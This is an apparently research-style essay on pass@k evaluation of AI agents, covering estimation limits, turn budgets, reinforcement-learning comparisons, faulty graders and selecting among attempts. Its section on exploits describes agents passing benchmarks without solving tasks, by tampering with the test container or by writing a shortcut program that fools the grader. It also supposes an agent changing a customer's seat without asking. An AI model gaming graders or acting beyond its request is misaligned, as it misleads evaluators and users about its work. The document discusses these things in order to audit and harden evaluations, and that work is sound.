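The method assumes that a beta distribution describes the tasks reasonably well. A beta distribution has no group of tasks at exactly p = 0, so the forecast approaches 100% as k grows, even for an agent like Split, whose actual pass@k never would.

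Adding more tasks doesn't remove this dependence. With one attempt per task, Even, Split and Spread all succeed on half of the tasks, however many tasks there are. Even with more attempts per task, different agents can still produce the same results. Suppose a fourth agent, Twin, has p = 0.146 on half of the tasks and p = 0.854 on the other half. With three attempts per task, Twin and Spread both solve 31.25% of tasks zero times, 18.75% once, 18.75% twice and 31.25% three times. But Twin's pass@20 is 97.9%, while Spread's is 87.5%.

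*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that such pairs of agents exist for every n and every k above n. The cause is the same mismatch between polynomials that rules out an unbiased estimate when k exceeds n, and even unlimited tasks don't remove it. Except in some special cases, the data are consistent with a range of pass@k values. Singh and Singh calculated that range for pass@1,000 from Brown and colleagues' published results for two Llama models.

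| Problems and model | Pass@1,000 from 10,000 attempts | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to nearly 100% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| School maths, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Competitive programming, Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

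These ranges assume that the evaluator has unlimited tasks, so a real benchmark would add sampling error. They also look very different when expressed as failure rates. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, the lowest and highest failure rates compatible with 16 attempts differ by a factor of more than 2,600, which matters to anyone who needs to know how rare the remaining failures are. The ranges at 64 attempts are encouragingly narrow, but Singh and Singh warn that they depend on the exact mix of tasks and that no simple summary of difficulty predicts them.

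The beta forecast did worst on the school maths problems, where it underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 85. Llama-3-70B solved one of the 127 problems only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem in more than a fifth of attempts, and a smooth beta distribution cannot represent such an outlier. The resulting error in pass@1,000 was only about 0.2 points. For competitive programming, the pass@1,000 forecast was off by about four points, although the failure rate forecast looked far more accurate.

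Pass@n also limits the possible values of pass@k for k > n, however p is distributed. If u is the true share of tasks still unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after k attempts lies between u^(k/n) and u. An agent with a pass@20 of 80% has u = 0.2, so its pass@40 must be between 80% and 96%. At k = 1,000 the range widens to between 80% and practically 100%, so pass@20 alone is a poor guide to pass@1,000.

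Neither Kazdan and colleagues nor Singh and Singh tested multi-turn agents. Because agents are expensive to run, evaluators often stop at 4 to 32 attempts, where the ranges can still be wide. Both analyses also require each attempt to start fresh and have the same p. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that reflect on a failure or use error messages from one attempt to repair the next.

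*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a formula for agents whose failed attempts stay in the conversation and affect the later ones. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each attempt after a failure succeeds with probability p₁, the chance of success within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K − 1)]

With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.2, at least one of five attempts succeeds 79.5% of the time. The ordinary pass@k formula, using p = 0.5 measured from clean starts, gives 96.9%.

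## Comparing agents across attempts and turns

A pass@k curve measures an agent under one turn limit, and changing that limit can change which of two agents scores higher. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model on questions that require searching, before and after further training. With at most two searches per attempt, the original model answered 31.6% of one set of questions correctly and the trained model 29.9%. With at most five, the scores were 18.6% and 27.8%. A comparison of the two models therefore has to state both the number of attempts and the turn limit for each attempt.

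### What extra attempts can't replace

Pass@(k,T), which Zhai and colleagues introduced, is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt can take at most T turns. To estimate it, they ran 64 fresh attempts on every question at each value of T, counted the successes and applied the usual pass@k formula. In their experiments, a turn is one search and its result. At T = 0 the agent must answer from memory, so pass@(k,0) is the ordinary pass@k of a model without tools.

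Zhai and colleagues' main example is the "bridge question", such as one asking for the nationality of a certain film's director. The agent has to look up the film to learn who the director is before it can search for the director. If a hundred attempts each looked up only the film, they would all find the director's name, but none would have looked up the director. They conclude that more attempts can't make up for the missing search.

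Their own results support a weaker claim. They tested 100 bridge questions, each with its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The search tool returned the one paragraph that best matched the query. The untrained agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored as follows:

| Searches allowed | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
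| 1 | 30.7% | 49.2% | 60.9% | 67.0% |
| 2 | 34.1% | 50.9% | 65.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77.0% |

Extra attempts can't replace the first search, since 64 attempts from memory solved only three questions. With one search, the agent solved 67 of the 100 questions at least once. It may have already known one of the two facts, guessed the answer, or found the second paragraph directly, which isn't difficult when there are only ten. A second search raised the total to 76, so only about nine questions seem to need it. That number would probably be higher on the open web, where an agent is much less likely to find the right page by accident.

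### Attempts against turns at equal cost

An evaluator with money for more testing can run more attempts or allow more turns in each one. Zhai and colleagues compare the gain from doubling the attempts, pass@(2k,T) − pass@(k,T), with the gain from allowing one more turn, pass@(k,T+1) − pass@(k,T), and recommend spending on the option with the larger gain.

This comparison is fair only when T = 1. Doubling k adds up to k × T turns, while raising T by one adds up to k. With one search per attempt, both changes double the number of searches. With five searches per attempt, doubling the attempts adds five times as many searches as adding a turn, so it should produce a larger gain.

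It is simpler to fix the total number of searches and see how best to divide them. For the untrained agent on bridge questions, the published figures give:

| Total searches allowed | One search per attempt | Two searches per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.7% (2 attempts) | 34.1% (1 attempt) |
| 8 | 55.9% (8 attempts) | 50.9% (4 attempts) |
| 16 | 60.9% (16 attempts) | 58.4% (8 attempts) |
| 32 | 64.6% (32 attempts) | 65.4% (16 attempts) |
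| 64 | 67.0% (64 attempts) | 71.6% (32 attempts) |

When the total number of searches is small, more attempts work better than longer ones, because the agent can solve many questions with a single search but often doesn't. After about sixteen attempts, it has solved most of those questions. The rest are more likely to need a second search, so longer attempts then work better. Zhai and colleagues advise allowing two searches first and adding attempts afterwards, but on these figures that is the wrong order when only a few searches are possible.

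However, their advice is right for a user who must accept a single answer, because that answer is correct 34.1% of the time with two searches and 30.7% with one.

The table also treats the limit as the cost, although agents often stop before reaching it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the actual cost of search agents by adding the price of the text the model processed to the price of each tool call. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, with separate limits on searches and pages opened.

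| Limit for each tool | Correct | Average searches | Average pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |

Raising the limit tenfold less than doubled the cost. Liu and colleagues found that the agent often quit with most of its budget unused because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

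Two attempts with a limit of 10 cost about as much as one with a limit of 100. Their pass@2 could be anywhere from 10.3%, if the agent always solved the same questions, to 19.5%, if every question were equally hard for it. The longer attempt's 12.6% falls within that range, so the evaluator would have to measure pass@2 to know which option solves more questions.

### When more turns lower the score

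Zhai and colleagues give a proof that pass@(k,T) never falls as the turn limit T rises. They reason that an attempt that succeeds within two turns would also succeed under a limit of five, because the agent can leave the other three turns unused.

The untrained agent's results contradict this. The opening example came from 100 comparison questions, which ask the agent to look up two things and compare them. Its pass@1 on these was 31.6% with two searches, 20.1% with three and 18.6% with five. Each figure comes from 6,400 attempts, so luck might explain a difference of two points but not thirteen. Its pass@64 was 82% with both two and five searches, so with five it could still solve about as many questions but solved them less often.

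The proof assumes that the agent behaves identically under every limit until it finishes. That would be true if the evaluator ran one set of attempts with a high limit and then counted how many had succeeded by turn two, three or five. But Zhai and colleagues ran fresh attempts for each limit, and the agent may behave differently in those. It isn't clear what changed, since the prompt they published doesn't mention the limit. Perhaps the agent answered sooner when it was about to run out of searches, and was distracted by irrelevant paragraphs when it had more searches left.

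An agent that knows its limit has a more obvious reason to behave differently. Liu and colleagues added a short note after each tool result giving the number of calls used and left. With a limit of 10 for each tool, the note raised Gemini's score on BrowseComp from 10.3% to 12.8%, close to the 12.6% it scored with a limit of 100 and no note. The agent also opened nearly twice as many pages. With a limit of 100, the note raised Gemini's score to 14.6%, and two other models improved by one to two points. All three gains were larger than the reported variation between runs, though each score is an average of only three runs.

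Knowing the budget helped in these tests, but it could also hurt. A coding agent told it has three turns might submit a simple fix, while the same agent told it has thirty might start rewriting the program and break it. Its pass@(k,T) would then fall as T rose, because the announced limit is part of the agent's configuration and changes its success rate p.

Extra turns can make a passing attempt fail, even if the agent isn't told about them. When a grader checks the final state of a database, the attempt can continue after the database is correct. Suppose the airline agent has put the customer on the right flight by its third turn, and in its fourth it changes her seat without asking. The attempt passes with a limit of three turns and fails with a limit of four.

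An evaluator can measure how quickly an agent finishes by running long attempts and recording the turn on which each one succeeded. To predict how the agent will perform under a turn limit in deployment, it is safer to run new attempts with that limit, and to tell the agent the limit if it will also be told in deployment.

### Curves that meet, cross or part

Much of the debate about pass@k curves is over whether reinforcement learning lets an agent solve new tasks or only makes it more reliable on tasks it could already solve. In this training, an agent attempts tasks, a grader marks the attempts, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful ones. To investigate this question, researchers plot the same model's curve before and after training, a comparison missing from the ARPO paper. "Untrained" here means only that a model hasn't had this particular training.

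The most common method in these studies is GRPO. The agent attempts each training task several times, and the method reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the agent learns nothing from the task. In a group of eight attempts, the agent succeeds at least once 94% of the time on a task with p = 0.3, but only 8% of the time on a task with p = 0.01. Most of the learning therefore comes from tasks that the agent already solves fairly often, so pass@1 could plausibly rise a lot while pass@k at large k hardly changes.

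Here is an invented agent on ten tasks, with three ways that training might change it:

| Agent | Success rates on ten tasks | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.2 on eight, 0 on two | 16% | 53.8% | 80% |
| Steadier | 0.6 on the same eight, 0 on two | 48% | 79.2% | 80% |
| Narrower | 0.9 on six, 0 on four | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| Wider | 0.2 on all ten | 20% | 67.2% | 100% |

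The Steadier agent's curve meets the untrained agent's because both can solve the same eight tasks, and with enough attempts both almost always do, even though the Steadier agent succeeds more often per attempt. The Narrower agent starts far ahead, but the untrained agent overtakes it at k = 7 because training left the Narrower agent unable to solve two of the tasks. The Wider agent is only four points ahead of the untrained agent at k = 1 but twenty points ahead at k = 50.

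Two pass@k curves can meet because both agents have solved nearly every task in the benchmark. Even if one agent leads at k = 64, the other may still be able to solve the extra tasks. By the 3/n rule, an agent that has failed a task 64 times could still have a success rate of almost 5% on it.

### Crossing curves in mathematics

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that pass@k curves cross on single-turn problems. They compared models of several sizes before and after reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and sampling settings for both. The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on every maths benchmark, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher at k = 128 without the training. As another model trained,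 its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell.

The success rates on individual problems changed much as the Narrower agent's did. After training, more problems had success rates near 1 and fewer had rates of 0.1 or 0.2, but more had a rate of 0. On a difficult maths contest, the untrained model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

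A model that writes hundreds of answers to a maths problem may get one right by chance, which could favour the untrained models at large k. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the solutions to school maths problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The untrained model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of its problems, and the trained model on 23, so few of these problems were solved by luck alone. The curves also crossed in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

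Another possible cause is that trained models give less varied answers. Raising the trained model's temperature until its choices were as random as the untrained model's improved its pass@k slightly but did not close the gap, so reduced variety explains only part of it.

The crossing seems to depend on the training method. *CurveRL* (2026) changes how much weight training gives each problem. In its experiments, two standard methods again fell below the untrained model at large k, to varying degrees, while the new method stayed above it in nine of ten comparisons, at up to 1,024 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a curriculum, which controls the problems a model trains on, often raised pass@k at both small and large k. Both papers used small models, and some of their benchmarks are contests with only a few dozen problems.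 Still, their results are evidence against treating the crossing as a general law of reinforcement learning.

### Do tools change the picture?

Yue and colleagues suggested that agents might learn more from reinforcement learning if they could interact with an environment over many turns. Zhai and colleagues tested this with three versions of the same model. The first had no further training. The second learned by reinforcement learning on 200 search questions, half bridge and half comparison, making eight attempts at each question with up to five searches per attempt. The third learned by imitating one worked example for each of the same 200 questions. Each version then made 64 attempts at each of 100 new bridge questions.

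| Agent, up to five searches | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81% |
| Imitation | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73% |

After reinforcement learning, the agent did slightly worse on a single attempt but solved four more questions at k = 64, the opposite of the result in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training taught the agent to solve questions it couldn't solve before with any number of attempts.

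Six questions are weak evidence for that conclusion. Only the trained agent solved five of them, and only the untrained agent solved the other. If training made no difference, each question would be equally likely to favor either agent, and a sign test shows that a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1, in either direction, would occur about 22% of the time. The usual margin of error for the difference is about 4.7 points either way, so the true effect could be between a loss of one point and a gain of nine.

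Zhai and colleagues try to rule out chance by redrawing each question's 64 results at its observed success rate. This gives 2 to 8 questions gained and 1 to 5 lost. They treat both ranges being above zero as confirmation, but a count can never be negative, and the two ranges overlap. The method also lowers totals, because a question solved once in 64 attempts has no successes in more than a third of the redraws, and a question that was never solved can't gain any. The trained agent's total of 81 is above its redrawn range of 74 to 80, which suggests that several of those questions were solved only once or twice.

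We also don't know what a second training run would have produced. After 850 of its 1,000 training steps, the same agent had a pass@64 of 78%, so most of the four-point lead appeared in the last 150 steps.

There is stronger evidence of a difference between reinforcement learning and imitation. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the imitation agent never solved, while the imitation agent solved only one that the other agent never did. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The difference is probably because the imitation agent's later attempts often repeated earlier ones. Over 64 attempts at a question, it used an average of 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the untrained agent and 46 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. These results don't show that imitation made the agent worse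 than it was before training. It solved three questions that the untrained agent never did and failed to solve seven that the untrained agent did, a difference that could easily be luck.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain from reinforcement learning to better use of the first search result. On the five questions that only the trained agent solved, the untrained agent had found the right first paragraph but failed to follow it up, for example because it reworded its first question or picked out the wrong name. These failures fit their explanation, but two other results don't. The trained agent led by the same four points at k = 64 (71% to 67%) when only one search was allowed, so that neither agent could follow up with a second. It also gained four points on comparison questions, where neither search depends on the other.

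Some of the improvement may come from learning to give an answer. With no searches, the untrained agent solved 6% of the comparison questions in 64 attempts and the trained agent solved 24%. Comparison questions often name both possible answers, so a guess should be right fairly often. The untrained agent must rarely have given a short answer that the grader could match.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that tools matter. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on a grid-crossing game, programming with test feedback, tool calls, database queries and command-line work. The trained agents stayed ahead of the untrained ones as k rose to 128. The result held for three training methods, and for two models from other families that they tried on one task each. No single comparison is conclusive,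 but chance is a much less likely explanation for all of them than for the result on six search questions.

### When turns are scarce

The lead was much less secure when Zhu and colleagues cut the number of turns. They fixed k at 8 and gave each agent a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the usual limit. The prompt always stated how many turns were left. The table gives the lead of the 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO over its untrained version, in percentage points:

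| Task | Full limit | Quarter | Half | Three quarters | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game | 70 turns | −1.6 | +6.0 | +9.4 | +10.8 |
| Programming | 10 turns | −4.8 | +4.5 | +8.7 | +10.7 |
| Tool calls | 24 turns | −0.5 | +2.0 | +5.8 | +3.8 |
| Database queries | 10 turns | 0.0 | +3.4 | +5.6 | +12.5 |

The differences of about half a point may be noise. The reversal in programming probably isn't, because it was even larger in the 8-billion-parameter model. With that model, the trained agent led 66.5% to 56.8% with all ten turns and trailed 31.5% to 42.8% with a quarter of them.

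A tight turn limit can make some tasks impossible, which would bring both agents' scores closer together under the same low ceiling. Zhu and colleagues calculated that ceiling for each benchmark, for instance from the shortest path across the grid, and both agents scored well below it. Programming and database tasks have no such ceiling, since every turn is a complete submission and a perfect agent would need only one.

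They then compared individual actions by putting both agents in the same situation and sampling 16 next actions from each. They scored each action by its exact value in the grid game or by the share of unit tests that the code passed. The trained agent's actions were better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations. After a deliberate mistake, such as a step away from the goal or a bug added to the code, the trained agent's actions were better in about two thirds of situations. Starting from the same damaged code, the trained agent succeeded 38.5% of the time and the untrained agent 22.9%.

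So the trained agents had mainly become better at recovering from errors, which requires extra turns. An agent with ten chances to submit a program can get away with a careless first version, but an agent with two or three can't. Training that always allows the full number of turns gives the agent little reason to get things right the first time.

If that explanation is correct, training with varied turn limits should help. Zhu and colleagues tried this, picking a random limit for each group of attempts, from 10% to 100% of the usual one. With a quarter of the turns, the smaller model's programming score rose from 29.2% to 38.1%, above the untrained model's 34.0%. Its score with all ten turns also rose slightly. The weakness under tight limits therefore comes from how these agents were trained, and testing them only at the full limit would not have revealed it.

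The training method matters too. In the grid game, two other methods kept the smaller agent about eight points ahead even with a quarter of the turns. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the game lets those methods evaluate individual moves accurately, which is rarely possible in realistic tasks.

### A business agent whose curves meet

Milletarì and Kundu found another pattern in an agent that handles business workflows. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on the 507 tasks of Thinkingbox-Bench before and after reinforcement learning, with 20 attempts per task. Average pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, with gains ranging from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in banking support. The two versions no longer differed clearly at pass@5 and were almost identical at pass@20. This looks like the Steadier agent, and Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could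 already do.

The benchmark left little room for any other result at k = 20. Li and colleagues reported that the untrained model already had a pass@20 of 89.35%, so even a perfect agent could have gained no more than 11 percentage points. The untrained model failed all 20 attempts on only 54 tasks.

Results on individual tasks changed more than the averages. Success rates rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Both versions failed every attempt on 35 tasks, so the trained model solved 19 of the 54 tasks that the untrained one had failed. Since pass@20 barely changed, the trained model must also have failed about 19 tasks that the untrained one had solved. Much of this difference is probably luck, because tasks with a low p often switch between solved and unsolved from one set of 20 attempts to the next. Still, equal pass@20 scores don't prove that two agents can solve the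 same tasks.

### How far the results fit together

The business agent is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model in single-turn problems but adds new abilities when the model has tools. This agent works over many turns, and its pass@k curves before and after training still met. The small gain on bridge questions gives the idea little support.

Room for improvement explains more of the difference between the two results. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the smaller untrained model solved between 26% and 62% of tasks within eight attempts at the full turn limit, depending on the benchmark, which left many tasks for the trained agent to gain. The untrained business agent had already solved nearly 90% of tasks by its twentieth attempt. A training method that raised low success rates equally in both settings would therefore produce a lasting gap in the first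 and curves that meet in the second.

The range of k also matters. The maths curves crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts, and Milletarì and Kundu stopped at 20, so we can't tell whether their two curves would stay together or cross at higher k. The lead that Zhu and colleagues found at k = 128 is stronger evidence against a crossing, at least for their tasks.

Turn limits explain reversals within one study better than they explain disagreements between studies. On bridge questions, the agent trained by reinforcement learning led by four points at k = 64 whether it had one search or five. Milletarì and Kundu didn't vary the turn limit. Their trained agent may have a higher pass@1 because it recovers better from errors, and it may lose that advantage under a tighter limit, but nobody has tested this.

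The small sample is the simplest explanation for the result on the bridge questions. The estimated range, from a loss of one point to a gain of nine, is compatible with almost anything the other studies found. If Zhai and colleagues had used 200 questions and seen the same pattern, with ten gained and two lost, the sign test's p-value would have been about 4% instead of 22%. Repeating the training a few times would help even more, because extra questions can't establish whether the next trained agent would perform the same way. The most useful test would run both agents at several turn limits on a benchmark where the untrained agent still fails many tasks after 64 attempts.

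## What pass@k assumes about checking the result

Pass@k counts a task as solved if the grader accepts any one of the k attempts, so the comparisons between trained and untrained agents all assume that the grader is right. If the score is also meant to describe what a user would get, it assumes that someone could tell which attempt was the good one. Both assumptions matter even when the evaluator has avoided the mistake Jiang and colleagues described, and has counted whole attempts rather than unit tests.

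### How false successes add up

Suppose an agent can't do a task at all, and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of its attempts. The grader's errors raise the agent's pass@1 on this task from 0 to 2%, its pass@5 to 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%, and its pass@50 to 1 − 0.98^50 = 63.6%.

More generally, suppose the true success rate is p, and the grader accepts every correct attempt and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The recorded success rate is then p + (1 − p)f. The table uses f = 0.02.

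| True success rate | Recorded success rate | True pass@50 | Recorded pass@50 | Share of recorded successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 99.5% | 99.8% | 85% |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 39.5% | 78.0% | 34% |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0% | 63.6% | 0% |

The errors matter little on easy tasks and most on the hardest ones, which also determine how far the curve rises at large k.

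How quickly grading errors inflate pass@k as k grows depends on how they are spread across tasks. Suppose the agent can't do any of a hundred tasks. If the grader accepts 2% of attempts on every task, pass@50 is 63.6%. If it accepts every attempt on two of the tasks and none on the others, pass@50 is 2%. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't work out from that rate alone how much of a high pass@50 is false.

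Wrongly rejecting correct attempts does less harm to pass@k if it happens at random. A grader that rejects 10% of correct attempts lowers p from 0.3 to 0.27 and pass@5 from 83.2% to 79.3%, and the loss shrinks as k grows further. But some graders reject a valid solution every time, and some tasks are impossible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited recorded failures on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were wrong. One task was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data, so its pass@k would be zero for any k.

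### Weak tests

Brown and colleagues found faulty software tests in 2024, when they made hundreds of attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite. For 11.3% of the tasks, the tests could give different results when rerun on the same patch. In two of these tasks, some of the agent's patches depended on the order of Python sets, which isn't fixed, so they passed only when the order happened to be right. Removing the tasks with unreliable tests made little difference to the overall results. They found the opposite error in a set of programming contest problems, where the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

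Newer benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, partly because the older benchmark's tasks had increasingly leaked into training data. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice after an audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. Many of the faults, such as tests that require details missing from the instructions, make tasks harder. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, while human engineers put the figure at 9.4%.

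A more direct way to audit a grader is to give it attempts known to be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this for 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It built near misses from each task's reference solution by removing one step or slightly changing one value. It also tested harmless variations that should still pass and a run in which the agent did nothing.

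The grader handled every case correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near miss, and it rejected only 53% of the near misses on average. If an agent that can't do such a task made one of these mistakes at random in each attempt, it would get a false success within five attempts about 96% of the time. A real agent may well repeat the same mistake, and Zhang and colleagues built the near misses themselves, so their audit doesn't measure how many published successes are false.

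On the remaining 24 tasks, the reference solution left the database unchanged, and on 23 of these an agent that did nothing received full marks. Such an agent would score 15.8% on the 146 tasks at pass@1, pass@50 and pass^50, so running more attempts would not reveal the problem.

The other audited benchmarks had similar gaps. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written tests, the grader still gave full marks to a correct patch after one block of its changes was removed. In another benchmark, the grader for a data-processing task compared five totals and gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

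### Lenient judges, guesses and exploits

Many agent benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and its verdicts can change between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the model judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, twice on identical input at temperature 0, and the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. If a judge's verdicts on wrong answers also change between runs, an agent that submits the same wrong answer five times gets five chances to pass.

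A judge may also be too generous overall. In *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, three models judged 285 runs without seeing the verdicts of the benchmark's own grader. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 53% of the runs, while the grader passed 14%. The three judges agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. They agreed much more when they could see the grader's verdicts, so an evaluator who uses a judge to check a grader should hide the grader's verdicts from the judge.

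A judge can also be lenient despite high overall agreement. *Back to Basics* (2026) compared a model judge with programmed checks on web tasks. The two agreed 93.1% of the time, but the judge passed the attempt in 201 of the 253 disagreements. The programmed checks also had errors, including one that let an agent join a meeting without the passcode.

A grader can also correctly accept an answer that the agent only guessed. An agent that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, or 76% of the time if the question has four options. A high pass@64 on the comparison questions that Zhai and colleagues used is therefore weak evidence that the agent searched well. Open-ended questions reduce this problem, as does requiring the agent to show the evidence it used.

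Agents can also pass by exploiting the grader. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official graders ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify and accepted the output without verifying it.

An agent can exploit a weak grader without tampering with it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-dynamics task whose grader gave full marks to a 134-line program that never simulated a fluid. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task's instructions and set one of the error measurements to zero. The three strongest models wrote real solvers, but the score didn't distinguish these from the shortcut. If an agent takes such a shortcut in 2% of attempts, it has a 63.6% chance of a false success at k = 50, the same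 as with a grader that has a 2% error rate.

### Auditing the rare successes

False successes make up the largest share of successes on tasks the agent rarely passes, so evaluators should start with tasks where c/n is very low, such as one or two successes in twenty attempts. For each success, they should read the trajectory, inspect the final files or records, and rerun the grader on the saved result. If the success was false, they should correct c and recompute the score.

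This takes less work than it may seem. If an agent solves five of 100 tasks exactly once, the evaluator has only five passing trajectories to read for those tasks.

Brown and colleagues ran a check like this on school maths problems, reading three answers marked correct for each problem they sampled. On problems where the model succeeded at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 answers had sound reasoning, one had faulty reasoning, and three matched an error in the answer key. On problems with a success rate above 75%, all 30 answers were sound. The sample is small, but it fits the pattern in the table above. Most of the rare successes were real, which is a reason not to discard such successes without reading them.

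Software can do some of the reading. *AgentLens* (2026) scores the trajectories of successful coding attempts by comparing them with several other passing solutions. This comparison is harder on the tasks that need it most, because when an agent solves a task only once in twenty attempts, its other attempts provide no passing solution to compare against.

Auditing successes only on tasks with a low c/n won't catch a grader that accepts nearly everything, because c/n is high on the tasks it grades. The evaluator can catch many such graders by running an agent that does nothing and by grading a few deliberate near misses. The evaluator should also read a sample of failures, because auditing only successes can't find correct attempts that the grader rejected, so it can only lower the score.

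### Picking one attempt out of five

Even with a perfect grader, a high pass@k helps a user only if someone can identify a successful attempt. On a task where each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, at least one of five attempts succeeds 83.2% of the time. But a user who picks one of the five at random gets a correct result 30% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

Voting may not help either. At least three of the five attempts are correct only 16.3% of the time, so if all the wrong attempts give the same answer, a vote does worse than a random pick. If the wrong answers are all different, two correct attempts are enough to win, and a single correct attempt ties with the other four and has a one-in-five chance of being picked. The vote then succeeds 54.4% of the time, which is much better than the 30% from a random pick but far below 83.2%.

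Voting also works only if answers can match. Two correct patches may have almost no code in common, so developers of coding and computer-use agents usually select an attempt with tests or a model judge. And the user has to be able to discard the other four attempts, which she can't do if they have already changed her booking.

The gap can widen as the number of attempts grows. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer maths problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They chose final answers by voting, by a trained scoring model, and by a combination of both. Over the same range, the biggest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting can't select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts, even though that answer raises pass@k.

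### What selection recovers in practice

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. The agent attempted each task ten times, each time writing a patch and a test for it. The selector ran all ten tests on all ten patches and kept the three patches that passed the most tests. A model then wrote new tests to distinguish those three and chose one.

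| Source of the patches | Random pick | After selection | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts by CodeMonkeys | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% |
| One patch from each of five systems | 60.9% | 66.2% | 80.8% |

Selection recovered 11.6 of the 24 points between a random pick and pass@10 and accounted for only about 6% of the total cost. Combining tests with a model mattered, because a model choosing directly among all ten patches did worse than counting passed tests.

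Selection among patches from five different systems recovered only about a quarter of the gap. Ehrlich and colleagues call the 80.8% a pass@5, but it isn't one in the usual sense because the systems have different success rates.

Selecting the best attempt is harder for computer-use agents, since each attempt is a long series of clicks and screenshots. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a selector called Behavior Judge. It compares the screenshots before and after each action, writes a short account of what changed, and has a model compare the accounts of all the attempts and choose the best attempt. On 361 OSWorld tasks, choosing from ten attempts raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%.

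Behavior Judge raised the smaller GPT-5 Mini's score from 49.8% to 60.2%. WebJudge, a selector that scored each attempt separately and took the one with the highest score, raised it only to 50.4%. The agent's pass@10 must have been at least 60.2%, because Behavior Judge could succeed on a task only if at least one attempt was correct. If WebJudge chose from equally good attempts, it missed a correct one on at least 9.8% of the tasks. A score after selection therefore measures the agent and the selector together, and an evaluator should name both.

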